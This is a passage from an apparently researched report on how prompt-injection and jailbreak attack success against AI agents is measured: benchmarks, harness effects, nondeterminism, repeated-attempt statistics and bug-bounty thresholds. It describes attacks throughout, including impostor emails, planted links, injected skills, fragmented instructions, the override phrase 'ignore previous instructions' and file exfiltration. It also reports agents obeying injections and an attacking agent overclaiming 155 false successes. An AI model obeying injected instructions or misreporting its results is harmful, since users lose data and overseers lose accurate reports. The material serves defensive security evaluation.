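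Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, found that WASP's original attacks no longer worked on recent models. In one of the user's tasks, the agent could comment on an issue report without reading the description that contained the attack, so they changed the task to make the correct comment depend on the description. They also gave the reports less suspicious titles and used another model to rewrite some of the attacks after seeing why they failed.

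Against an undefended agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger attacks succeeded 17% of the time (±8 percentage points), which Nikolić and colleagues call a lower bound. The agent's basic ability to use GitLab hadn't changed, so incapacity can't fully explain the original failures.

As with filters, a defence can also get credit for attacks that would have failed anyway. *Prismata* (2026), which describes a defence for web agents, reports that the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% without the defence to 0.7% with it. It separately reports that the defence itself neutralised 93.1% of attacks, so roughly 6% got past the defence and still failed.

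### When following the attack takes too much work

An agent that is able to carry out an attack may appear to resist it only because following the injection is too much work. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) raises this possibility about WASP, where the user's task takes one or two steps but some of the attacker's goals require many steps on other pages.

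They adapted WASP into 42 tasks that vary how much effort the attacker's goal requires. The agent may be able to achieve the goal on the current page, one page away or several pages away, and one added goal requires only opening a link. They also adapted 65 tasks from *RedTeamCUA* and wrote 78 new ones in which the attacker substitutes a false value for one the agent needs. In one new task, the user wants to send a sales report to a colleague, and the attacker writes from an address that closely resembles the colleague's, so sending the report to the attacker takes the agent the same amount of work as sending it to the colleague.

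The table gives the attack success rates for agents without added defences. For Qwen, an attack counts as successful if any of three runs succeeded, while the GPT rates come from single runs, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

| Tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from WASP | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Adapted from *RedTeamCUA* | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Substituted values | 43.6% | 38.5% |

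The pattern is consistent with the idea that effort matters, but doesn't establish that it does. In the adapted WASP tasks, the agent can finish the user's request without engaging with the injection, whereas in the *RedTeamCUA* tasks it has to read the content that carries the injection. That difference could explain the higher rates instead. Comparing easy and hard goals within the WASP set would be fairer, but only two or three of its 42 attacks succeeded against each model, which is too few to be useful.

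Seip and colleagues ran ten tasks they considered hard on two newer models through Anthropic's computer-use service, with its default safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 had the best result in the study. It completed all ten of the user's tasks and no attack succeeded, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for its resistance. Claude Sonnet 5 completed eight and sent the sales report to an impostor in the other two. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since zero successful attacks in ten would still be plausible if the true success rate were 25%. Some of the resistance attributed to the models may also have come from the safeguards.

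### Engagement and completion in newer models

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger comparison of eight models in the same harness on nine simulated websites. It uses five types of attack. Four appear on the web page, as ordinary page content, pop-ups, distracting elements or advertisements. The fifth adds hostile text to the user's own instruction.

A page attack can have two stages. The agent first sees a planted button or link, and if it clicks, it reaches a page designed to get it to complete the attacker's goal. The engagement rate is the share of page attacks in which the agent clicks. Code checks the website at the end of the run to determine whether the attack succeeded, so neither the engagement rate nor the success rate depends on a language model's judgement.

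| Model | Engagement rate, page attacks | Attack success rate, all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1% | 17.2% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.5% | 37.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 50.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 47.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.9% | 15.2% |

The last two models seem to complete more attacks than they start only because the second column includes the attacks in the user's instruction. Those attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. An attacker who can only write on a web page couldn't use them, so the overall rate overstates that attacker's chances.

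Comparing the two measures for a single type of attack avoids the problem. Averaged over the eight models, agents clicked on 52.4% of pop-ups, but pop-up attacks succeeded only 17.1% of the time. For distracting elements, the rates were 47.0% and 17.8%. Counting each click as a successful attack would have overestimated the success rate about threefold.

For the newest models, the engagement rate shows where page attacks failed, which the success rate can't. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely clicked on the planted buttons and links, so most page attacks on them failed before it mattered whether the agents could complete the attack. The adaptive search was limited because the attacker could vary its text and placement only within a fixed set of options, so a different kind of page attack might get more clicks.

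The success rate can miss harm done during a run, because Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harm is still in place when the run ends. If the agent makes a private page public and later reverses the change, they record a near miss, even though someone could have copied the page in the meantime.

### When testing the model alone misses a failure

Errors in the opposite direction appear when testers take the model out of the agent system. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.0 Flash inside and outside an agent system, starting with 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused 38 of them and Gemini refused 44. An automated attacker then rewrote the refused requests over four rounds and got GPT-OSS-20B to comply with 15 of its 38 (39%) and Gemini with 22 of its 44 (50%).

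Next, the researchers built a sales assistant for online shops out of six cooperating agents. They recorded every action the model took in a run, which came to 29 actions with GPT-OSS-20B and 27 with Gemini, and attacked each action with its full context.

Prompts that had worked on the model alone often failed in the whole agent. They succeeded 57% of the time on average with GPT-OSS-20B and 28% with Gemini when inserted as a user message, and they never worked on Gemini when inserted as the output of a tool. Testing the model alone therefore overstated the danger of these prompts.

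The result changed when the attacker could use the agent's context to revise its prompts. Both models then complied with some requests that they had refused in every rewritten form outside the agent. Attacks also succeeded more often when the model was using tools than when it wasn't, at 46% versus 37% for GPT-OSS-20B and 24% versus 15% for Gemini. The abstract's figures of 24% to 60% are relative increases, and the absolute difference is nine percentage points for each model.

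Some of the new successes may have come from the attacker having more attempts. Inside the agent, it had five rounds per request instead of four, and it could make attempts at more than two dozen different actions. A fair comparison would give the model alone the same number of attempts. The study also covers only one application and two models that are now old.

The ranking is perhaps the more worrying result for a developer choosing a model. Gemini complied more often than GPT-OSS-20B when tested alone but less often inside the agent. This isn't a strict reversal, because the two models faced different sets of refused requests, but testing the models alone would have poorly predicted how they ranked inside the agent.

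*Mind the Gap* provides only limited evidence for end-to-end testing. Wicaksono and colleagues attacked one recorded action at a time and scored the model's response, so their agent-level test was a series of single-step tests. The results support giving the model a realistic context, as Bazinska and colleagues do, but they don't show that a tester needs to run the whole agent.

### The same attacker in two harnesses

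The security company Lasso Security studied how the harness affects an attacking agent. According to TechTalks' *Why benchmarking AI models in a vacuum*, Lasso's researchers built an agent that attacks other AI applications and ran it in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the open-source deepagents. They kept the agent's instructions, its one permitted tool and its targets the same. Five models each attempted 20 missions, such as extracting confidential data, five times in each harness, for 1,000 runs in total.

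The harnesses performed almost identically on average, but some results differed greatly between them. Kimi K2.6 won 22 of its 100 runs in deepagents, with 14.3 turns per attack, and only one in the Claude Agent SDK, where its attacks lasted a single turn. The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, and the software that translated between the formats seems to have cut the attacks short, so the poor result there reflects a compatibility problem.

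Content filtering also varied by harness. Both harnesses sent their requests through the same Microsoft Azure service, which blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents and none from the SDK on the same four missions. The harnesses package the same prompt differently, which apparently changed what the filter blocked. A developer who tests a filter on plain text could therefore get results that don't hold for requests from a particular harness.

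The study also found that the attacking agent often misjudged whether it had succeeded. In the runs it graded, it claimed 303 successes, 155 of them false, and missed 30 real ones. Its count would put the success rate at about 42%, but the true rate was 25%. These figures imply about 720 runs, not the full 1,000. An engineer at Lasso recommends planting a secret in the target and checking for an exact match, so that no one has to judge whether an attack succeeded.

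Lasso changed the attacker's harness, so its study doesn't show how much a harness affects the security of the agent under attack. *MUZZLE* offers some direct evidence, since GPT-4o finished the same attack more often in one harness than in another. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that changing how a harness shortens old tool results and responds to stalled work can alter a coding agent's success on ordinary tasks. The same change could plausibly help an agent finish an attack it would otherwise have abandoned, although the study didn't test attacks.

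### Predicting future risk from the gap

The number of attacks an agent starts but doesn't finish could be used to forecast how often a more capable model would cause harm. If the agent only lacked the ability to finish, a more capable model should complete those attacks. *RedTeamCUA* allows a check on this reasoning. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 25 of 50 full runs and failed for lack of ability in another 22. Attacks on a model with the same resistance and no trouble navigating or finishing might therefore be expected to succeed in about 47 runs, or 94%.

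Claude Opus 4.5 came fairly close to that prediction, at 83%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was well below it, at 50%, because it recognised half of the injections. A developer could not have predicted from the earlier results when resistance would improve. The low engagement rates of the newest models in *ANGLER* are further evidence that models can become more capable without becoming more vulnerable.

The success rate remains the better estimate of how much harm the tested attacks would do today. But when the attempt rate is much higher, a developer shouldn't rely on the success rate staying low. It could rise if they improve the harness or connect a more capable model with similar resistance to attacks. An attacker may also be able to succeed without either change by choosing a shorter task that the agent can already finish.

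When both rates are near zero, there is no gap to interpret. The model may be resistant or the attacks may be weak, as with the live-model runs in *Parallax*. Testing with stronger attacks might show which explanation is right, but testing more capable agents won't.

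## How random variation in the model affects measured results

Suppose testers send 60 hostile emails to an email assistant on Monday, and 25 of the attacks succeed. On Tuesday they send the same emails to the same assistant, and 29 succeed. The assistant may have become easier to attack, or the difference may be chance. The testers can't tell which unless they know how much the results vary between identical tests.

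### What can change between two runs

| Source of variation | Can the tester fix it? |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes on their own hardware, but often not on a hosted service |
| Rounding differences on the server | Yes on their own hardware, at some cost in speed, but not on a hosted service |
| Changes the provider makes to the model or its filters | Partly, by requesting a specific version, or fully, by running a downloaded model |
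| State of the test environment | Yes if it is simulated and resets after each run, but not on a live website |
| A language model that judges success | Yes, by replacing it with a check in ordinary code where possible |
| The attacker's own search | Yes, by reusing the same attacks, but the test is then no longer adaptive |

A tester can make the random choice of tokens repeatable by setting a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed does not prevent rounding differences, which change the tokens' probabilities. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain on a user's behalf, found that rerunning a scenario with seeded sampling could still give a different result because the server processed requests in batches. With three different seeds, one of the models it tested followed injected instructions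 57%, 46% and 47% of the time.

Testers have less control over a hosted model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, outputs still diverged at a small number of tokens. It also notes that the same downloadable model can perform differently across providers, perhaps because some providers format prompts differently or store the model's numbers less precisely.

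A provider can also update a model without announcing it. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, guarded against this by treating any response from the wrong model version as a failed call. They also alternated between the conditions they were comparing, so a gradual change in the service would have affected every condition.

Changes to a provider's filters can affect measured results as much as changes to the model. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do. In some runs, the provider's safety filter stopped the agent before it finished, and the benchmark counted the attack as unsuccessful. A looser filter could have changed those results even with the same model and harness.

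The environment can change too. For example, new posts on *MUZZLE*'s test forum pushed the planted text out of the agent's view. Even in a private test mailbox, a message left over from one run can affect the next.

If a language model judges whether attacks succeeded, its verdicts can vary for the same reasons the agent's outputs do. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) lists such judges among the systems that people wrongly assume are repeatable at temperature zero. Jin and colleagues used coded checks for their main results and a language model as a second opinion. For one agent, the code counted 69 successes in 155 cases and the model counted 66, but the two methods disagreed on 11 cases.

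An automated attacker also adds variation, because it may find a strong attack in one search and miss it in the next. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated two kinds of search with three seeds against four models. The standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

A search for attacks can also select one that succeeded only by luck. If an attacker tries 25 versions of an email and keeps whichever one works first, that version may fail on most later runs. Wu and Lim therefore tested the best attack from each search with five new calls and counted a success only if at least three worked. One of their 510 cases passed this check partway through the search but failed it at the end.

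### Why temperature zero doesn't settle the matter

A hosted model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely token, because rounding varies with how many requests the server processes together in a batch. Thinking Machines points out that exactly the same set of requests always produces the same results, but a tester controls only their own requests.

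In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 outputs then matched, but the software ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this method to SGLang, a system for serving models. Testers who run their own models can therefore remove this source of variation.

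Evaluators also need to keep the hardware the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs at temperature zero could change significantly with the number and type of graphics processors. Two laboratories could get different answers from the same model and prompt, even if each could repeat its own results exactly.

Random variation in the model can affect security results. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) attacked groups of trading agents at temperature zero and ran 31 combinations of attack and agent design three times each. The attack success rate for the same combination differed between runs by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The paper treats differences of a few points between attacks as indicative rather than conclusive.

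A perfectly repeatable test at temperature zero could still give the wrong result for a deployed agent. Suppose an email assistant's next token determines whether it forwards a file, and the model gives forwarding a probability of 10%. At temperature zero the assistant never forwards the file, so the measured attack success rate is zero. If the deployed assistant samples from the model's probabilities, the attack works 10% of the time. Testing at temperature zero can also overstate the rate, because a 60% chance of forwarding becomes 100%. A real output involves many tokens, so the relationship is rarely this simple, but the test still doesn't show which behaviors occur only some of the time.

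*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* recommends random sampling with several runs when testers have the resources. This is better for estimating risk, provided the temperature matches the deployed agent's. Temperature zero is more useful for finding a fault in the harness, because variation makes the fault harder to trace.

### The chance of success in repeated attempts

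If an attack has a probability p of working on each attempt, it has a probability 1 − p of failing. When attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. The chance of success on each attempt stays at 1%, but the attacker needs only one success.

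CAISI measured the effect of repetition by trying the attacks for its five harmful goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%.

If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, the formula would give a much larger rise. An attack would fail 25 times in a row with probability 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, so nearly every attack should have succeeded at least once. Either the attacks differed in difficulty or the attempts were not independent.

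Differences in difficulty alone could explain the result. In an invented example, 54% of the attacks always work, 28% work one time in ten, and 18% never work. The average on a single attempt is about 57%. After 25 attempts, nearly all of the 28% have worked at least once, bringing the total to 80%. CAISI's two averages fit many other mixtures, so they don't show how many attacks would never have worked.

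*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. An agent reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in another. A third attempt at the remaining flaws brought the total to 64, and more attempts added nothing. If every flaw had been equally difficult, three attempts should have brought the total to about 90.

When cases differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula always overestimates how many will succeed within k attempts. Testers can avoid this by repeating each case and counting how many succeed at least once. That count still applies only to an attacker who sends the same attack every time. A real attacker may do better by learning from failures, or worse if the first attempt alerts someone who blocks them.

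### What zero successes prove

Suppose testers run an attack 100 times and it never works. The true success rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough that 100 attempts missed it. To find out how high it could plausibly be, the testers can look for the rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If testers see no successes in 100 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3%. With any higher true rate, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. When there are no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

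An attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. The table shows how many attempts without a success it takes to rule out that kind of risk.

| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
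| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% |

The last column is a worst case consistent with the test, and the true risk may be far lower. But a developer who expects attackers to make 50 attempts can't rule out a serious risk after only 100 test attempts, even if none succeeded.

The calculation also applies only to the kind of attempt the testers made. They learn little about how the assistant handles one email by running a different email 100 times. Running ten emails ten times each gives 100 results but only ten different attacks, and if the assistant nearly always treats the same email the same way, the 90 repeat runs add little information. Even 10,000 failures with old attacks don't set an upper limit on a new attack's success rate.

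### One hundred answers to each request

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition and counting can change a result. A jailbreak is an attempt by a chatbot's own user to get an answer the model would normally refuse. The study isn't about agents, but the same counting problems arise when testing them.

The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, without rewording them or adding any attack. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. With one answer per request, all three scoring methods gave a success rate of zero. The researchers then collected 100 answers to each request and counted a request as successful if any answer was scored as a success.

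| Scoring method | One answer | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase appears | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Language model checks for a specific, convincing answer | 0% | 50% |

One of the researchers also read the answers and informally judged that about 42% of the requests had produced at least one success, which agreed closely with the language model's scores. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 would keep refusing. The 100% figure, however, is mostly an effect of the scoring, since some answers that contained no refusal phrase were incoherent.

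Counting an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds also makes the result more vulnerable to scoring mistakes. Suppose a scorer wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as successes, and its mistakes are independent. Over 100 harmless answers, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. A scorer that seems accurate on single answers can therefore be nearly useless for deciding whether any of 100 answers succeeded.

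The 50% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. If each of the 25 successful requests had produced only one, 25 of the 5,000 answers, or 0.5%, would have been harmful. The true share of harmful answers could be higher, but 50% and 0.5% could both accurately describe the same experiment.

Wu and Lim count an attack as successful only if a majority of runs succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak only if every repeated evaluation succeeds, because a single success may result from random variation in the model or the judge. The table shows the chance that an attack counts as successful under each rule, assuming five independent runs.

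| Success rate per run | Any run succeeds | At least three succeed | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

If an attacker can keep trying, it makes sense to count an attack as successful when it works in any run. Requiring it to work in every run identifies reliable attacks, but would dismiss an email attack that steals a file half the time. Benchmarks use different rules, and companies that pay for reports of security flaws also have to decide how often an attack must work to qualify.

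The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on another small model, Vicuna. Repeatedly rewording the request succeeded on 64% of requests, while using a fictional story succeeded on 32%. However, the rewording method could generate up to 25 answers per request and the story method only one. When both could generate up to five, the rewording method fell to 16% and the story method rose to 66%. The change also reduced the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

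### Stable totals can hide changing results

The Monday and Tuesday totals at the start of this section come from Jin and colleagues' benchmark. They ran the same 60 attacks three times on OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.4. The attacks covered 30 risk categories, with two attacks in each, and the categories were grouped into six broader areas. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten in each area.

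| Area of risk | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Running compromised code | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupting or leaking outputs | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory, audit and recovery | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Poisoned knowledge and supply chains | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total out of 60** | **25** | **25** | **29** |

The average success rate was 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Jin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the overall rate is fairly stable for this agent.

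The individual results are much less stable than the totals. The first two runs had the same total, but the differences within areas mean that at least 12 of the 60 cases changed outcome. A developer who stopped after the first run would have thought that attacks on outputs were among the least successful, but in the second run, only attacks using misleading context succeeded more often than attacks on outputs.

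The number of successes was the same in all three runs for only 16 of the 30 categories. In 27 categories it varied by no more than one, which the researchers take as a sign of reasonable stability. That is a weak test, because the count in a category with two cases can't vary by more than two. Even where the count was the same, different cases may have succeeded in each run.

This variation matters when testers compare defences. When Jin and colleagues tried a set of runtime protections on Claude Code with another model, successful attacks went from 19 to 20 out of 60. An unchanged agent could easily vary by that much between runs. The result for Codex was more promising, as successes fell from 25 to 18 when they added written safety guidance, but they ran the defended version only once.

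Repeating the same 60 cases also doesn't show how much the result depends on which cases were chosen. If the true success rate is 44%, the rate measured on a random sample of 60 cases would typically differ from it by about six percentage points. Reducing that uncertainty requires more cases rather than more runs of the same ones.

Results for small groups of tasks can vary more between runs. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI attacker could trick personal agents into sending money or revealing secrets, for example by posing as a relative. They ran six combinations of model and scenario group three times each. The standard deviation of the attack success rate across the three runs ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1. Each group had at most ten tasks, so a change in one result moved the rate by at least ten points.

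He and colleagues expect the full benchmark of 320 tasks to give more stable averages. That is likely, although they repeated only the small groups. They attribute all the variation to the attacker's choice of words, but the agents' own sampling could also have contributed unless it was deterministic.

### Repeating a run, a rate or a finding

A result can be reproducible in different ways, and each requires different records.

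| What another tester wants to repeat | What the original testers need to record |
|---|---|
| The exact run | Every context, model output and tool result; the starting state of the environment; model and software versions; sampling settings, seed, hardware and batch size |
| The success rate | The result of every run of every case; the counting rule; sampling settings; the versions of the agent and judge; the dates of the test |
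| The finding, on another model | The tasks, harness and attacks; how the attacker developed the attacks, including the feedback and number of attempts; the results of the comparison condition |

Repeating a failed test exactly helps a developer find the cause of the failure. With a hosted model, nobody outside the provider can record the batch size or guarantee that the same version will remain available. Jin and colleagues list the exact versions of their agents' software but identify the models only by name and link, so their test can't be repeated exactly if a provider updates a model under the same name.

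A success rate can be stable even when no two runs give the same result for every case. Another tester needs the result for each case to check the rate, because the total alone would have hidden the 12 or more changes between Jin and colleagues' first two runs. Wu and Lim logged every request and response. In five new calls per case after the search, the model never chose the attacker's action in 488 of 510 cases, chose it once or twice in four, and chose it at least three times in 18. An average success rate would not have shown that most cases were consistent.

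An attack success rate that is stable on one model may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues compared attacks that hide an instruction in fragments with attacks that state it openly, using the same kind of adaptive search for both. The fragmented attacks succeeded more often on all seven models, but the difference was much larger on some models than on others. On Qwen-3.6-27B, the success rate rose from 9.9% with open instructions to 71.6% with fragmented ones, while on GPT-4.1 it rose from 56.8% to 58.0%.

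The same change to an attack can even have opposite effects on different agents. An earlier benchmark had found that telling a model to ignore its previous instructions made attacks more effective against some agents. Wu and Lim added the same instruction to attacks on Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions instead of writing text. It reduced successful attacks from nine in 510 to zero.

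Evaluators testing another model can reuse the old attacks to see whether they transfer, or run the search for attacks again. A new search shows whether an attacker with the same method and effort can succeed against the new model, which is usually more relevant to its security.

### What a replay keeps and loses

Replay, which feeds recorded model outputs through the harness, avoids most of these sources of variation. If the email assistant once proposed to forward a private file, a developer can save that tool call and test it against every new version of the permission check. The model doesn't run, so its provider can update or withdraw it without affecting the test. In *SEA*, code calculates financial losses and attack success from the agent's actions, so the same sequence of tool calls always gets the same score.

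Replaying a recorded call doesn't show how often the model would make it. A call that appeared once in 1,000 runs looks the same in a replay as one that appeared every time. The developer can preserve some of this information by saving all 1,000 outputs, including the harmless ones, but the frequencies apply only to the original model, context and settings.

A recording also can't show how the model would respond to changes. Suppose the new permission check blocks the saved forwarding call. A live model would see the error message and might paste the file into a reply instead, but the recording contains only what the model did when nothing blocked it. If the prompt or tool descriptions change, a live model might never make the saved call.

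Jia and colleagues' method captures some of this behaviour by replaying part of an AgentDojo run and then letting the live model take over. It measures how much the model varies after reading the injection, but not how often the agent would reach the injection.

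## When an attack that works only sometimes counts as a vulnerability

Suppose a researcher reports that a hostile email made an email assistant forward a private file in 10 of 100 runs. The developer has to decide whether that is a vulnerability, whether to pay the researcher and what to change. Because the attack works only sometimes, the developer needs a rule about success rates.

Researchers and companies use different rules. Some call an agent vulnerable if an attack works once. Some accept a report only if the attack works a minimum share of the time. Others ignore the rate and ask whether the code around the model acted on an output it should have checked. An attack that gets an agent to leak a file in 10% of attempts counts under the first rule, but not under the second if the minimum is 50%. Under the third, the developer has to find out why nothing stopped the file from leaving.

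### One success is enough

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on 18 models would install malware. The attacker's instructions came from the user, from a poisoned document that the agent retrieved, or from another agent. For each model and route, the researchers used six versions of the prompt and ran each up to three times, for at most 18 trials. They called a model vulnerable to a route if the malware ran in even one of those trials. By that standard, 17 of the 18 models were vulnerable to the user's prompt, 15 to the poisoned document and all 18 to the other agent.

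Counting an attack as a vulnerability if it succeeds even once makes sense when the attacker can keep trying. Scoring mistakes can make this count unreliable, but they were unlikely here because the researchers counted a success only when the malware connected to their own machine.

However, the label depends on how many times the testers try the attack. A model that obeyed 5% of the time, independently on each trial, would have a 14% chance of being labelled vulnerable after three trials and a 60% chance after 18. If it were labelled vulnerable, it would have the same label as a model that obeyed every time. The rates for individual prompts are more informative. The best version of the poisoned document worked 77.8% of the time across the models, and the best version of the request from another agent always worked.

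A "not vulnerable" label is weak evidence too, since 18 independent failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 15%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the tests gave the agent full terminal access with minimal security instructions.

### A minimum success rate

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that pays outside researchers for reporting attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. To qualify, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

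OpenAI doesn't explain the figure in its announcement, but a minimum helps staff confirm a report before paying for it and helps engineers check that their fix worked. If an attack works half the time, five failures in a row after a fix are fairly good evidence that it worked, because an unfixed agent would produce them only 3% of the time. For an attack that works 1% of the time, engineers would need about 345 failures in a row for the same confidence.

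Attacks with a success rate close to the minimum may pass or fail by luck. Suppose staff run each reported attack ten times and accept it if at least five runs succeed. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, while one with a true rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many runs it uses.

A submitted attack that falls below a minimum success rate may also be weaker than the best attack possible. A company that rejected the 11% attack in CAISI's experiment and looked no further would have missed the weakness that better attacks exploited 81% of the time.

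OpenAI set the 50% minimum for a programme covering risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, so it is not OpenAI's definition of one. Staff can move reports to the separate Security Bug Bounty. The minimum applies only to hijacking by a third party. For other harmful actions by its agents, OpenAI asks for evidence of plausible and material harm and states no rate.

### A 1% attack sent to many users

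Suppose an attacker sends an email to 200,000 people whose assistants all read it, and the attack steals a file 1% of the time, for an expected 2,000 thefts. Another attacker plants instructions in a document that 50 people's assistants read, and that attack works 60% of the time, for an expected 30 thefts. A minimum success rate of 50% would count only the second attack as a vulnerability.

A company can use a minimum success rate to choose which reports its staff will handle. To set a safety threshold, it would have to decide how much harm is acceptable, and the harm also depends on how many agents the attack can reach and how much damage each success does.

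The estimate of 2,000 assumes that nobody intervenes, but the attack would also fail 198,000 times, and any of those failures could alert a user or lead the provider to block the email. The estimate doesn't require the results to be independent, unlike the formula for repeated attempts on one target.

tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a blog post, argues that a 50% minimum would exclude most real findings. In its example, an agent makes a million tool calls a day, and an injection with an 8% success rate causes 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That total is right only if every one of the million calls is exposed to the injection, which is unlikely. But even 1,000 exposed calls would produce about 80 transfers.

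Some critics consider even rates far below 50% unacceptable. In tests of Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". That figure is an average across 123 test cases, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's minimum. Some of the attacks could work every time, and those would qualify for OpenAI's bounty.

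### What Anthropic, Microsoft and Google ask for

Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 requires reproducible steps and a working proof of concept but sets no minimum success rate. It mainly separates problems in infrastructure and code, which the programme covers, from problems with the content of a model's responses, such as jailbreaks, which go to a separate email address.

Prompt injection is hard to place on either side of that boundary. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how a researcher got Claude to send a user's private data to the researcher's own account through Anthropic's file service. Claude's network access was restricted, but it could still reach that service. Anthropic first classified the report as a model safety issue, then acknowledged that such data theft was in scope. Both classifications were reasonable, because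 the attack required a model that followed the injected instructions and a gap in the network restriction.

A behavior can also occur every time and still not count as a vulnerability. For example, if a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking for permission, other software on the computer may run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the setting on.

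Microsoft requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version of the product and to have a severity of at least Moderate. For its Zero Day Quest event, the severity must be Important or Critical. The reproducibility requirement does not specify how often the attack must succeed. Microsoft also asks researchers for the conversation ID, which could help staff examine the original run even if the attack fails when they repeat it.

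Google's AI bug bounty ranks reports by their effect. The most serious category, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, is attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. TechRadar includes prompt injection among the vulnerabilities covered, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. Both could be partly right if Google pays for the harm an injection causes and not for the injection alone.

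Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks. An abuse risk often comes from a feature that should stay available, so the company has to limit how far people can exploit it at scale. A model's tendency to follow instructions in an email resembles an abuse risk, while a permission check that ignores pasted text is a loophole.

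### When the flaw is in the code

Under a rule based on code, an attack counts as a vulnerability if the software should not have trusted the model's harmful output, however often the model produces it. In a follow-up test, for example, Lupinacci and colleagues gave agents a tool meant only for checking a network connection, but the tool would also run extra commands included in its input. All three models passed on the attacker's commands when these came from the user or a document. When the request came from another agent, the models passed on only the network address, and the attack failed.

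Lupinacci and colleagues treat the successful attacks as the models' failure to recognise a known kind of attack. Under a code-based rule, the flaw is in the tool and was there even when the attack success rate was zero. The developer can fix it by making the tool accept only a network address.

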